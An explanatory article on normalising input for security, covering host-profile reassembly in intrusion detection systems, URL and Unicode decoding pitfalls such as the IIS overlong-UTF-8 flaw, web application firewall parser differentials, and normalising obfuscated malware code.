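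Shankar and Paxson built a prototype, modified a NIDS to use its profiles, and tested about 6,700 hosts. The hosts' rules varied widely. Using the profiles added very little runtime overhead to the NIDS, since the probing happens beforehand.

Keeping the profiles correct is harder. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) point out in *Evasion Techniques*, a survey of attacks and defences, that a firewall may block the probes and a busy router may drop them, which distorts the results. A NIDS can instead guess each host's operating system from the packets the host normally sends (passive fingerprinting). This creates no extra traffic but fails if the host never sends a revealing packet. Both methods also assume that an address belongs to one machine, but many networks use network address translation (NAT), which lets several machines share an address, and DHCP, which assigns addresses temporarily.

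### Target-based reassembly in Snort and Suricata

A year later, Roesch (2004), in *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*, announced an experimental Snort component that reassembled fragments by the rules of the machine receiving them, which Roesch called target-based reassembly, and thanked Shankar and Paxson for the framework. Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, later cited evasion as the reason for rewriting Snort's fragment reassembly. Replying to a published evasion of Snort, mwatchinski (2006), in *Re: Verified evasion in Snort*, explained that administrators could now set the rules for each IP address, including how long the host waits for missing fragments. A NIDS that gives up too early loses fragments the host still holds.

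According to Paxson, a separate Sourcefire system called RNA built the profiles. Snort reads them from a host attribute table. A host missing from the table gets a default policy unless the administrator has configured its address elsewhere. Tatistcheff (2010), in *Re: Host Attribute Table Question*, recommended choosing the default to suit the network's most common operating system. Cisco's *IP Defragmentation Options*, part of a firewall manual, lists seven policies for fragments and gives a limit of 255 profiles.

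Suricata has a similar setting, in which the administrator lists addresses under policies such as "linux", "bsd" and "old-solaris". Filling in the lists can be confusing even for one machine. In the Suricata forum thread *Documentation on host-os-policy*, a user had found four different suggestions for a single Linux server and asked which was right.

Manual profiles are impractical on large networks. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017) calls Snort's table "an unmanageable solution" where NAT and DHCP are in use. An earlier active mapping feature was no longer supported, so the researchers had Snort treat every host as a Windows machine.

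### Profiles compared with a normaliser

| | Traffic normaliser | Host profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the path of all incoming traffic | Beside the path, working on copies |
| Side effects | Breaks traceroute and may slow some connections | None on users' traffic, though probes add some of their own |
| What needs updating | Rules for each protocol and the longest path inside the site | The distance, operating system and settings of every host |
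| Result of a mistake | Damaged or blocked traffic | A NIDS that misreads traffic to that host |

If a host's profile is wrong, the NIDS is again open to insertion and evasion for that host, and the error is hard to notice because everything on the network continues to work. An attacker can often identify the host's operating system with a tool such as nmap, assume that the administrator chose the matching policy, and look for an overlap that this policy gets wrong, since one is enough to evade the NIDS.

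In 2007 Paxson, who had helped to invent both approaches, saw no consensus but leaned towards normalisation. He named outdated profiles as a significant difficulty of modelling the receiving machine. It was also hard to tell what commercial products did, since many vendors promised resistance to evasion without giving details. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, a practitioner also prefers scrubbing fragments with PF but acknowledges that this has drawbacks.

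A site can combine the two approaches. Suricata can run as a passive monitor or in the path of the traffic, where it can also drop packets. Dropping packets helps with TCP's urgent data, which Suricata's manual describes as "essentially impossible" for a network device to interpret with certainty. Suricata reads the earlier example as "robot" under its "inline" setting and as "root" under its "oob" (out of band) setting. If neither reading is acceptable, it can drop packets that contain urgent data, though this can break programs that use such data.

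### How well the profiles match real machines

By 2012, target-based reassembly and similar measures seemed to be having some effect. Cheng and colleagues tested three detection systems and found that duplicate and overlapping data had become less effective at evading them, but splitting an attack into small pieces could still work.

Around 2020 several groups began to search automatically for packet sequences that a monitor and a host would process differently. Their programs mutated packets at random or analysed the code of a TCP implementation. These searches were good at finding new examples, but Aubard and colleagues argue that they could not show which overlaps were safe, because they did not try every overlap.

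Their own first study of 2025 did test all nine ways two pieces can overlap on four groups of operating systems (Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD), for a total of 36 comparisons per NIDS and protocol. The researchers set Snort and Suricata to the policy meant for each system, but Zeek has no such setting.

| Protocol | Suricata: mismatches out of 36 | Snort: mismatches out of 36 | Zeek: mismatches out of 36 |
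|---|---|---|---|
| IP version 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| IP version 6 | 9 | 6 | 28 |
| TCP | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Profiles help with TCP, where the rules have changed little since Snort and Suricata adopted them. Snort and Suricata each had a single error, on Solaris, while Zeek always keeps the oldest data and so matched only Windows. The results for IP are worse because the policies predate the changes to Windows and Linux.

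An operating system can also treat the same overlap differently depending on the packets around it. When the researchers tested the nine overlaps one at a time, Linux discarded three and reassembled six, but it discarded everything when they put all nine into one sequence of fragments. A profile that records one behaviour for each type of overlap cannot represent this.

For their second study, Aubard and colleagues built PYROLYSE, a tool that also tests three pieces at a time and varies what comes before and after them. This produced 10,362 tests for each version of IP and 4,642 for TCP. They left Snort and Suricata on their default policies, reasoning that few sites have the resources to configure every host. Zeek agreed with Windows in every TCP test, as did Snort with recent versions of FreeBSD. No other pairing of a NIDS with an operating system agreed in every test for any protocol.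 Snort's default IP policy imitates Linux, yet it disagreed with the latest version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, in 66% of the IP version 4 tests.

Host updates explain some of this. Five of the six operating system families had changed at least one reassembly rule within ten years. Only 44% of the IPv4 tests gave the same result on Debian 8 and Debian 9. A profile can therefore go out of date when a host upgrades its operating system, even if the network stays the same.

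Even a current profile may be wrong about three pieces if its rules come from tests with two. The researchers set Snort and Suricata to the right policy for each host and ran the 409 possible arrangements of three TCP segments:

| Host | Suricata: mismatches out of 409 | Snort: mismatches out of 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Debian 12 | 21 | 15 |
| Solaris 11.4 | 40 | 36 |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | 30 | 42 |

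With two segments, both programs had matched Windows, Debian and OpenBSD perfectly.

One cause is that Linux appears to join adjacent segments to save memory. Suppose the host is waiting for an earlier part of the stream and receives "A" for position 1, then "B" for position 2, then "CD" for positions 2 and 3. Debian 12 keeps the newer data when two segments start at the same position and the newer one is longer. A NIDS that compares "B" with "CD" under this rule reads "ACD". But if Linux has already joined "A" and "B" into "AB", that segment starts before "CD". Debian keeps the older data for overlaps of this kind, so the host reads "ABD".

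Aubard and colleagues tried to predict the results for three pieces by combining the rules for two with mechanisms such as this joining step. Their algorithms reproduced the behaviour of only 25 of the 61 protocol implementations. They recommend that a NIDS use profiles when two pieces overlap and raise an alarm when more than two do.

Such alarms would be less useful the more often harmless traffic contains these overlaps. The SANS article says overlapping fragments should not occur in normal traffic, but Handley and colleagues warned in 2001 that conflicting ones do. Aubard and colleagues found no measurement of this more recent than 2008 and called for a new one.

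Some failures occurred whichever host's policy the NIDS used. Bugs in Snort and Suricata left a hole in the data reassembled from certain arrangements of three fragments, so the NIDS could not inspect the missing bytes. Suricata's developers partly fixed their bug, while Snort's did not respond to the report.

As a long-term remedy, Aubard and colleagues propose that all operating systems adopt one rule, such as always keeping the original data. The ambiguity would then disappear as sites replaced old systems.

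### Encrypted traffic

TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, protects the data that TCP carries but leaves the TCP and IP headers readable, so a normaliser can still remove overlaps and a NIDS with a good profile can still rebuild the stream. But the rebuilt stream is encrypted, so searching it for "phf" is useless. Suricata does not decrypt traffic. By default, it stops searching the content once the two sides have set up the encryption and only continues to check for protocol irregularities.

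Reassembly still matters during the handshake because part of it is unencrypted. According to Aubard and colleagues, an attacker could use overlaps there to give the NIDS a false version of the server's certificate or of the encryption methods offered. One wrong bit is enough to corrupt a certificate. Both approaches also remain useful for protocols that a site runs without encryption.

A detector installed on the host has the decrypted request and reads the data exactly as the host does, so it needs no normaliser or profile. Handley and colleagues objected that the site then loses the cheap monitoring of many machines from a few points. Paxson pointed to a compromise in which the hosts cooperate with the NIDS as traffic arrives.

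## Decoding web requests and Unicode text before inspection

A monitor that has rebuilt a TCP stream correctly still has to interpret the web request inside it as the server will. Before a server opens a file, it translates the address in several steps, and each step accepts more than one spelling. Letters can be percent-encoded and, on Windows servers, written in either case. An address can also contain relative segments such as "..", which means "go up one folder", so "/docs/../staff" leads to the same place as "/staff". A poorly written decoder may accept several byte sequences for one character, and Unicode itself has more than one way to write many characters that look identical on the screen.

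### One address, step by step

Suppose that a filter in front of a Windows web server blocks outside requests for any address starting with "/staff/pay/". An attacker writes %2e for a full stop and %50 for a capital P. To read the address as the server does, the filter needs three steps:

| Step | Address after the step |
|---|---|
| None (as received) | /docs/%2e%2e/staff/%50ay/list.txt |
| Decode the percent signs | /docs/../staff/Pay/list.txt |
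| Resolve ".." | /staff/Pay/list.txt |
| Convert to lower case | /staff/pay/list.txt |

Only the last line starts with "/staff/pay/", so a filter that applies its rule any earlier misses the request. The order of the steps matters too. If the filter resolves ".." first, it finds none, because the dots are still encoded. Decoding then produces "/docs/../staff/pay/list.txt", which starts with "/docs/". If the filter converts to lower case first, "%50" is unchanged and later decodes to a capital P.

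The filter also has to decode as many times as the server. If the server decodes "/staff/%2570ay/list.txt" twice and the filter only once, the filter is left with "%70ay" and misses the request.

An attacker can also evade a filter that decodes twice as a precaution if the server decodes only once. For example, the server decodes "/staff/pay/%252e%252e/../list.txt" to "/staff/pay/%2e%2e/../list.txt". It treats "%2e%2e" as a folder name, which the ".." cancels, so it opens "/staff/pay/list.txt". The filter decodes twice, gets "/staff/pay/../../list.txt", resolves this to "/list.txt" and lets the request through.

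No fixed number of rounds of decoding is right for every server. In the mailing-list thread *are there lots of URLs that have non-UTF-8 percent-encoded octets in them?* (2008), one contributor pointed out that only the server knows what to decode and how often, and that some doubly encoded addresses must not be decoded twice. A filter can copy its server's settings, but this requires the same upkeep that made host profiles unreliable. It can also use Spotify's remedy, which is to decode twice and reject the address if the two results differ. If they are the same, further rounds change nothing, so it doesn't matter how many the server performs. The filter will then refuse some legitimate addresses, such as those for files whose names really contain "%70".

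### The IIS flaw of 2000

Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), checked addresses too early. A web server must refuse addresses that use ".." to reach files outside the website's folders. In October 2000 an anonymous forum post gave an address that got past this check, but other readers tried it without success.

*IIS %c1%1c remote command execution* (Rain Forest Puppy, 2000) described how the cause was found. The posted address failed on Rain Forest Puppy's test server but worked on a dozen sites that used foreign character sets. A script then tried all 65,535 combinations of two bytes in place of the odd pair in the address. Two worked on the test server and on the older IIS 4. They were "overlong" encodings of the slash and the backslash, both of which separate folders on Windows.

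UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for the basic Latin characters and two to four for the rest. The slash has the number 47, or 101111 in binary, and its correct form is the single byte 2F. Two-byte characters follow the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, in which the eleven places marked x hold the character's number. If someone pads 47 with zeros to fill those places, the result is

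11000000 10101111, or C0 AF in hexadecimal.

A decoder that extracts the eleven bits without checking whether the character needed two bytes gets 00000101111, which is 47 again, and returns a slash. Rain Forest Puppy concluded that IIS checked the path before decoding these bytes. The check therefore found no slash next to the dots, and IIS did not repeat it after decoding produced one.

According to Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (2000), the "canonicalization error" let a visitor reach any file on the same drive as the web folders, subject to the file's permissions. By default, those permissions let visitors run most operating system commands, so an attacker could delete data or upload and run a program. Microsoft had released a patch for a different canonicalisation flaw two months earlier, and it happened to fix this one too. Many administrators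 evidently had not installed it, since CERT/CC (2001), which coordinates reports of software flaws, later wrote that the flaw "has been widely exploited".

Besides the late decoding, the decoder itself was faulty. Florian Weimer pointed this out on the Bugtraq mailing list, since C0 AF was already invalid under RFC 2279, the UTF-8 standard of the time. A correct decoder would have stopped this attack even with the check in the wrong place. A passage in RFC 2279, which the SEI (Software Engineering Institute) quotes in its coding rules, had already warned about parsers that check the encoded form of their input and then interpret invalid bytes as characters. Microsoft's patch made IIS treat the whole address as invalid instead of converting the overlong slash into an ordinary one.

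Seven months later, Microsoft fixed a similar flaw in IIS with its *14 May 2001 Cumulative Patch for IIS*. This time the server checked the path after decoding it, but then decoded it again, a step CERT/CC called superfluous. An attacker could encode the dots twice, so that they were still encoded during the check and became ".." afterwards. A check protects the server only if it is applied to the exact string the server will use to open the file.

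### Several spellings of one visible character

Even text in perfectly valid UTF-8 can spell one visible character in several ways. The letter Ç is a single Unicode character, but a writer can also produce it with a plain C followed by a combining cedilla, a mark that attaches itself to the letter before it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between such spellings:

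- **Canonical equivalence** holds between spellings of the same character that should always look and behave alike, such as the two versions of Ç.
- **Compatibility equivalence** is looser. It also covers variants that may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, or the joined letters "ﬁ" and the separate letters "fi".

To convert a Unicode string to NFC (Normalization Form C), a program splits every character into its canonical parts, puts the combining marks in a fixed order and then recombines what it can. NFKC (Normalization Form KC) works the same way, except that the first step also replaces compatibility variants with their ordinary equivalents.

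Neither form merges characters that merely look alike. The Cyrillic letter "а" is a different letter from the Latin "a", although most fonts draw them identically, so an attacker can register "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters and pass it off as "paypal". For this case the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a separate "skeleton". A program computes it as follows:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, which matters for right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew.
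2. Split characters into their canonical parts, as for NFC but without recombining them.
3. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, a character or short sequence that a published table gives for everything of that shape.
5. Split the result into canonical parts again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The word "scope" has one variant that only NFKC merges with it and another that only the skeleton does:

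| First string | Second string | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ç, one character | Ç, a C and a cedilla | same | same | same |
| scope | ſcope, with the old "long s" | different | same | different |
| scope | ѕсоре, in Cyrillic letters | different | different | same |

NFKC turns the long s (ſ) of eighteenth-century printing into "s", the letter it stands for, while the skeleton table turns it into "f", the letter it looks like. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, lists 30 more characters on which they conflict, most of them decorative versions of capital I, zero and one. Neither mapping is wrong, but a program that uses the skeleton table in place of NFKC will turn "teſt" into "teft".

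#### Merging too much

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because doing so can change its meaning. NFKC turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. It also replaces the single character ¼ with a 1, a slash and a 4, so 1¼ becomes 11/4. NFKC is safer for identifiers such as usernames than for users' documents, because people rarely need superscripts in identifiers.

Skeletons merge far more. The table maps "m" to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, "rnodern". One project that paultendo describes removes this mapping to reduce false alarms. Latin and Cyrillic also share so many shapes that, according to the Unicode Consortium, a search for strings with a look-alike in another script will flag large numbers of legitimate words. The skeleton is therefore suitable only for comparison. A site can compute the skeleton of a new username, refuse the name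 if an existing username has the same skeleton, and otherwise store the name as the user typed it. It also has to recompute stored skeletons when it moves to a new Unicode version, because the table changes. NFC and NFKC do not have this problem as long as the text contains only characters that both versions define.

The order of steps matters here, as it does for paths. Suppose someone registers "PayPaI", with a capital I at the end. The skeleton table maps capital I to lower-case L, so a program that computes the skeleton first and then ignores case gets "paypal" and catches the imitation. If it converts to lower case first, it gets "paypai" and misses it. NFKC can also recreate the IIS flaw if the application applies it after checking for "/", because the wide slash used in East Asian text passes the check and then becomes an ordinary slash.

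Joining two NFC strings doesn't always produce an NFC string, because the second may begin with a combining mark that attaches to the last letter of the first. If a filter normalises two form fields separately and the application then joins them, the application may use text that the filter never examined in its final form.

### Firewalls and servers that parse differently

Many sites leave these checks to a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects requests before they reach the web server. The firewall divides each request into fields, such as address parameters, headers and parts of the body, and compares them with rules. A simple rule blocks the request if a certain parameter contains "DROP TABLE", a database command that deletes data. In ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, each rule can list the decoding steps to apply first, such as percent-decoding, resolving ".." and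 converting to lower case. ModSecurity applies them in that order to a copy of the field, and the server receives the original.

These steps help only if the firewall has found the right field. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues call it a "parser differential" when two components of a system interpret the same input differently. Insertion and evasion exploit such differences between a NIDS and a host. In a web request, such a difference can hide an attack that is not encoded.

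In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for these differences automatically. They tested five firewalls (AWS WAF, Azure WAF, Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity) in front of seven common web application frameworks. They began with simple attacks that every firewall blocked in its default configuration. A program then altered everything in the request except the attack, for example by inserting a stray byte into a header or removing a line break. It sent 373,670 requests with bodies in JSON, XML or multipart, the format for file uploads.

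A multipart body consists of parts divided by a separator, which is specified in a header. An old standard allows the sender to specify the separator in pieces. In one of the researchers' examples, the header contains both a complete separator and a different one in pieces. The firewall uses the complete one and finds a single harmless field. The framework joins the pieces, splits the body at the resulting separator and extracts the attack.

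The researchers counted a bypass only if the request passed the firewall and the framework then extracted the attack from it intact. Most of the firewalls let through malformed requests they could not parse, so without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as successes, although many were too damaged for any framework to read. The researchers also discarded alterations that contributed nothing.

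| Format | Unique bypasses | Kinds of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Multipart | 351 | 12 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |
| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| Total | 1,207 | 24 |

The total overstates the number of separate faults because it counts each pairing of a firewall with a framework, and can count two different stray bytes inserted at the same place as two bypasses. The 24 kinds of alteration are a better guide to the number of faults. The paper's abstract reports bypasses of all five firewalls, but its detailed results show none against AWS WAF. The AWS WAF result suggests that a commercial firewall can parse these formats strictly enough to prevent such bypasses.

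An attacker can use the multipart bypasses even on sites whose own forms use another format, if the server accepts both. Akhavani and colleagues took 100 "forgot password" pages, excluded about half for practical reasons, and found that more than two-thirds of the rest used the ordinary format for web forms. When they converted those requests to multipart, over 90% of the sites responded as before, though the sample was small, perhaps 35 sites. The vendors acknowledged the bypasses. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules with a newer set.

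#### HTTP-Normalizer

As a remedy, Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, which stands in front of the firewall and handles multipart requests. They generated its parser from the formal grammar in the standards. The parser stores each request in a data structure that cannot represent obsolete or optional features, and the program writes a new request from that structure. In their example, it changes "multipart/FoRm-dAtA" to lower case, removes unnecessary quotation marks around the separator and replaces tabs with spaces. It rejects requests that break the grammar or depend on an obsolete feature.

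In a test on 63 bypasses covering all 12 kinds of multipart bypass, the normaliser rejected 55 and rewrote 8. Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8 rewritten requests. The normaliser also accepted every valid request in a collection from the test suites of three software projects.

These tests support the design, but only for multipart requests. HTTP-Normalizer does not yet process XML or JSON, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses. The researchers did not test it on live traffic, which would have shown how often it rejects legitimate requests from old or faulty clients. They also did not run their search program against it. They considered this unnecessary because the firewall would block anything that was not among the bypasses they had found. That argument assumes that a few hours of searching had found every bypass. An adaptive attacker would look for requests that the firewall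 and server still parse differently after the normaliser has rewritten them.

### Repairing or rejecting malformed input

HTTP-Normalizer stopped most of the bypasses by rejecting the requests, as Microsoft's patch did with the overlong slash. Network software has traditionally tolerated more errors. Jon Postel, who edited the early Internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Many took this to mean that a program should quietly fix errors in its input.

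Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, use the theory of formal languages to argue against this reading. They treat a protocol's valid messages as a language, meaning a set of strings, and the receiving program as a machine that must recognise which strings belong to it. How hard this is depends on the language. A program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise the simplest languages, called regular. Context-free languages, which allow brackets to be nested to any depth, need only a slightly more powerful program. For some more complex languages, no program can decide in every case whether a string is valid, however much it is tested.

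Repairing damaged messages makes recognition harder, because the program has to know what the sender meant, and this depends on what other messages the sender could have written. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of a field that holds the length of the data after it. If the length is wrong, the receiver divides the rest of the message in the wrong places, and two programs that each make a reasonable guess may produce different messages. They advise developers to "be definite about what you accept", to keep message formats regular or context-free, and to generate the program that recognises them from a written grammar.

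They do not think Postel would have disagreed. One of the early standards told receivers to overlook technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear". Levine (2024), in *OT*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, gives a similar account from people who knew Postel. They understood him to mean that receivers should be tolerant where the specification is ambiguous, not that they should accept input that is plainly wrong.

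How a program repairs its input also affects security. The SEI lists several things that decoders do with invalid UTF-8: replace the bad bytes with a marker, delete them, read them in another encoding, decode them as if they were valid, or stop and report an error. If a program deletes an invalid byte from between two full stops after checking the path, it creates the ".." that the check was meant to find. Replacing the byte with a marker keeps the full stops apart. Repair is safest in a device that forwards the repaired version, as Handley and colleagues' traffic normaliser does. If a firewall repairs only its own copy, the server may repair the original differently.

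A filter that rejects all malformed input will also reject some from legitimate software. A shop that puts such a filter in front of its website may turn away customers with old browsers, who will blame the shop. Akhavani and colleagues concede that vendors have to balance security against the need to accept such traffic. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) doubt that any program can put correctness ahead of compatibility indefinitely. They limit their advice to software that its owners can update, which excludes some devices.

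Even so, Thomson and Schinazi think tolerance does more harm in the long run. Once most programs accept an error, new programs can make the same error without anyone noticing, and later programs have to accept it too. For example, some TLS servers used to drop the connection if a client's first message ended with an empty optional field. These servers were so common that programmers had to arrange their clients' messages to avoid this. Strictness can also sustain itself, because a faulty new program fails at once and its developers have to fix it. It is therefore easiest to impose when a protocol is new, and harder to impose on the web's established formats.

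A standard can also specify how to repair invalid input. Internet networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Its standard originally required a router to end its session with any neighbour that sent an invalid update. Few implementations followed this rule, because a single bad update would have cut off every route from that neighbour. Many discarded only the affected route. A later standard adopted this practice and gave exact rules for each type of error, so two routers that follow it will repair the same faulty update in the same way.

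## Rewriting obfuscated program code into a normal form

A filter that normalises web addresses can follow the steps a server takes, because standards and manuals describe most of them. Nobody has a similar list of steps for program code, where countless sequences of instructions can have the same effect. Malware writers exploit this through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to recognise or analyse. Metamorphic malware obfuscates its own code each time it makes a copy. *The Design Space of Metamorphic Malware* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2007) states that the purpose is to leave scanners with fewer constant patterns to search for.

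The early metamorphic virus W95.RegSwap only swapped some registers for others, so scanners could still find it with wildcards that match any register. W32.Evol inserts useless loads, replaces instructions with longer sequences and turns constants into calculations. Walenstein and colleagues estimated that the copy they studied could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ different direct descendants, far too many to write a signature for each. A scanner can instead run a suspicious program in an emulator, a software imitation of a computer, and look for known behaviour, but this is slow, and malware writers have tricks to defeat it.

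### Removing superfluous jumps

Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues (2005), in *Malware Normalization*, presented a program that undoes common obfuscations before a scanner examines the file. It outputs another program file, so it works with existing scanners. It has one algorithm for compressed or encrypted code, one for reordered code and one for junk code. Christodorescu and colleagues compared it to the traffic normaliser of Handley and colleagues.

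To reorder a program, an obfuscator shuffles the instructions in the file and connects them with jumps, so that the processor still runs them in the original order. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example based on the Netsky virus. These are eight of its 22 instructions:

| Line | Label | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | jmp lab | continue at "lab" |
| 4 | lop | cld | make certain later instructions step forwards through memory |
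| 5 | | jmp lah | continue at "lah" |
| 8 | laz | mov al, 99 | put 99 in the register al |
| 9 | | jmp lop | continue at "lop" |
| 14 | lab | mov edi, der | put the address of some data in the register edi |
| 15 | | jmp laz | continue at "laz" |
| 20 | lah | xor [edi], 1 | flip one bit of that data |

Apart from the jumps, the processor runs lines 14, 8, 4 and 20, in that order. A signature that lists these four instructions in the order they run doesn't match the file.

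The normaliser first builds a control-flow graph, in which each instruction is a node and an edge leads from it to every instruction that may run next. When the processor simply continues to the next line of the file, the edge is called a fall-through edge. The graph of a normalised program satisfies an invariant, a condition that holds at every node:

*If an unconditional jump leads to an instruction, exactly one fall-through edge leads to it too.*

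Only one instruction can come directly before another in the file, so if one path reaches an instruction by falling through, all other paths to it need jumps. If every path arrives by a jump, one unconditional jump is unnecessary, because the instruction could be put in its place.

In the listing, only the jump on line 1 leads to line 14, so line 14 breaks the invariant. The normaliser deletes line 1 and moves lines 14 and 15 there. The jump on line 15 is superfluous for the same reason, so the normaliser replaces it with lines 8 and 9. It goes on until no instruction breaks the invariant, which leaves:

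mov edi, der
mov al, 99
cld
xor [edi], 1

In the full listing, a conditional jump at the end of a loop also leads to "cld". The normaliser keeps this jump because the program takes it only sometimes. It removes 11 jumps, half of the 22 instructions.

When several unconditional jumps lead to the same instruction, the normaliser has to choose which to remove. The 2005 version removes the last one in the file. This rule is weak because the obfuscator shuffles the file, so two variants of a virus could end up in different forms. In *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues describe a revised version that chooses by comparing the instructions that lead up to each jump.

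### Deleting junk code

Once the jumps are removed, four instructions in the same example are adjacent. They copy edi to the stack, add 1 to the copy, load the copy back into edi and subtract 1 from edi. The register ends with the value it started with, so the four instructions are junk.

To find such code, the normaliser examines every hammock, a piece of code with a single entry and a single exit, which it can remove without breaking the paths around it. It uses a decision procedure, a program that answers yes-or-no questions about logical formulas, to check whether every register and memory cell has the same value after the hammock as before it, whatever the starting values. For edi, the formula is (edi + 1) − 1 = edi, which is true for every number. If every value is unchanged, the normaliser deletes the hammock.

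The revised version first tries methods that need less computation. It compares the hammock with a list of known junk, then runs the hammock once on random values. If any value changes, the hammock isn't junk. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and the normaliser uses a theorem prover, which cannot handle loops, and a model checker, which follows loops to a limited depth. It keeps any code that it cannot prove to be junk, so complicated junk may remain in the program.

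The useless loads in W32.Evol also remain, because they change the value in a register. Christodorescu and colleagues mention a looser definition that requires only the values the program will still use to stay the same, but they did not adopt it.

Pieces of junk can also overlap. Suppose a program adds 1 to a register, and an obfuscator changes this to "add 1, subtract 1, add 2, subtract 1". Deleting the first two instructions leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while deleting the last three leaves "add 1". The revised normaliser always deletes the largest piece, so it produces "add 1". In other cases this rule may not restore the original program, so analysts have to normalise a sample of a virus before they write a signature for it.

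### Tests on four commercial scanners

Christodorescu and colleagues tested the normaliser with Norton AntiVirus, McAfee VirusScan, Sophos Anti-Virus and ClamAV. They made 3,000 reordered variants of the virus Beagle.Y, altering 10%, 50% or 90% of the program, and a similar collection of variants with junk code. Norton and ClamAV detected all of them even without normalisation, because their signatures for Beagle.Y matched its data, and these obfuscations change only code. McAfee and Sophos missed many:

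| Share of program altered | McAfee, reordered | Sophos, reordered | McAfee, junk added | Sophos, junk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.8% | 33% | 65.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 5% | 44% | 27% |
| 90% | 49.7% | 0% | 17.1% | 4.4% |

After normalisation, every scanner detected every variant. For programs with half their code reordered, for example, Sophos rose from 5% to 100%.

The first test used only one virus, so the researchers repeated it for the revised version with ten viruses and newer scanners. This time, Norton and ClamAV missed between 10% and 33% of the variants, depending on the obfuscation. Normalisation again raised detection to 100% for all four scanners.

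These perfect scores come from tests that used only transformations the normaliser was built to undo, although the researchers modelled their obfuscator on tools that malware writers used. The 2005 tests also included no harmless programs, so they do not show whether normalisation causes false alarms.

The prototype was too slow for everyday scanning. Removing jumps took 10 to 15 seconds per program on average, and removing junk took about three minutes, because the normaliser had to query the decision procedures about every hammock. Reassembling the program also took some manual work, because the disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, sometimes made mistakes.

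### Simplifying code as a compiler does

Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga, in *Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware* (2006), reasoned that metamorphic malware has to analyse its own code before it can rewrite it. It also has to do this quickly, so its changes should be simple enough to reverse. Most of them make the program longer and less efficient. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, already have methods for removing such waste, and Bruschi and colleagues applied these to finished programs:

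1. Translate each machine instruction into statements that spell out everything it changes.
2. Replace variables with the expressions last assigned to them (propagation).
3. Delete assignments whose results the program never uses (dead code elimination).
4. Simplify the arithmetic, for example by changing 0 + t to t.
5. Where the outcome of a condition is now known, delete the branch that can never run.

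The normaliser repeats these steps until they bring no further improvement, since each can create work for the others. In one of their examples, slightly simplified here, the code uses a temporary variable t to change a:

t = a
t = t or b
a = a and b
a = not a
a = a and t

Propagation combines these into a = not (a and b) and (a or b), where a and b on the right are the original values. If nothing later uses t, dead code elimination removes both assignments to it. The one remaining statement computes the exclusive or of a and b, which a processor can do in one instruction.

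The researchers tested this on 114 samples of MetaPHOR, a virus that encrypts most of its code. They examined only the decryption routine, which the virus mutates in fewer ways than the rest. They did not expect all samples to reach the same normal form, so they described each by a "fingerprint" of seven counts, such as the number of conditional jumps and the number of edges in the control-flow graph. They then measured how far each fingerprint was from that of the original virus:

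| Distance from the original | Samples before normalisation | Samples after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 29 | 85 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 to 2.9 | 38 | 2 |
| 3 to 3.9 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 to 4.9 | 21 | 1 |
| Above 4.9 | 13 | 0 |

The counts are whole numbers, so a distance below 1 means an identical fingerprint. Normalisation raised the share of identical fingerprints from about a quarter to three-quarters and removed about 57% of the instructions. Most of the remaining differences arose because the disassembler had mistaken stray bytes after the routine for code.

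The researchers also compared the virus with 1,000 functions from ordinary programs. None had an identical fingerprint, but four were at a distance below 2. A scanner that accepted distances up to 2 would have found 104 of the 114 samples, but it would also have raised many false alarms, because large programs contain thousands of functions. Processing took less than a second for each virus sample, but between 0.2 and 8 seconds for functions in general and "an enormous amount of time" for whole Unix programs.

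#### Comparing control-flow graphs

Some viruses are hard to find even after normalisation because they scatter their code through the program they infect. Zmist, for instance, inserts pieces of its code among the program's own instructions and connects them with jumps. In *Detecting self-mutating malware using control-flow graph matching*, Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga therefore normalised the whole program, built its control-flow graph and searched for the graph of the virus inside it. Each node of the graph is a block of instructions without jumps, labelled with the kinds of instruction it contains. The match does not depend on where the blocks are in the file.

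Searching for one graph inside another is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. However, control-flow graphs have few edges for their size, and the search took under six seconds even in graphs of 25,000 to 50,000 nodes. Loading such a graph into memory took over three minutes, which the researchers blamed on inefficient library code.

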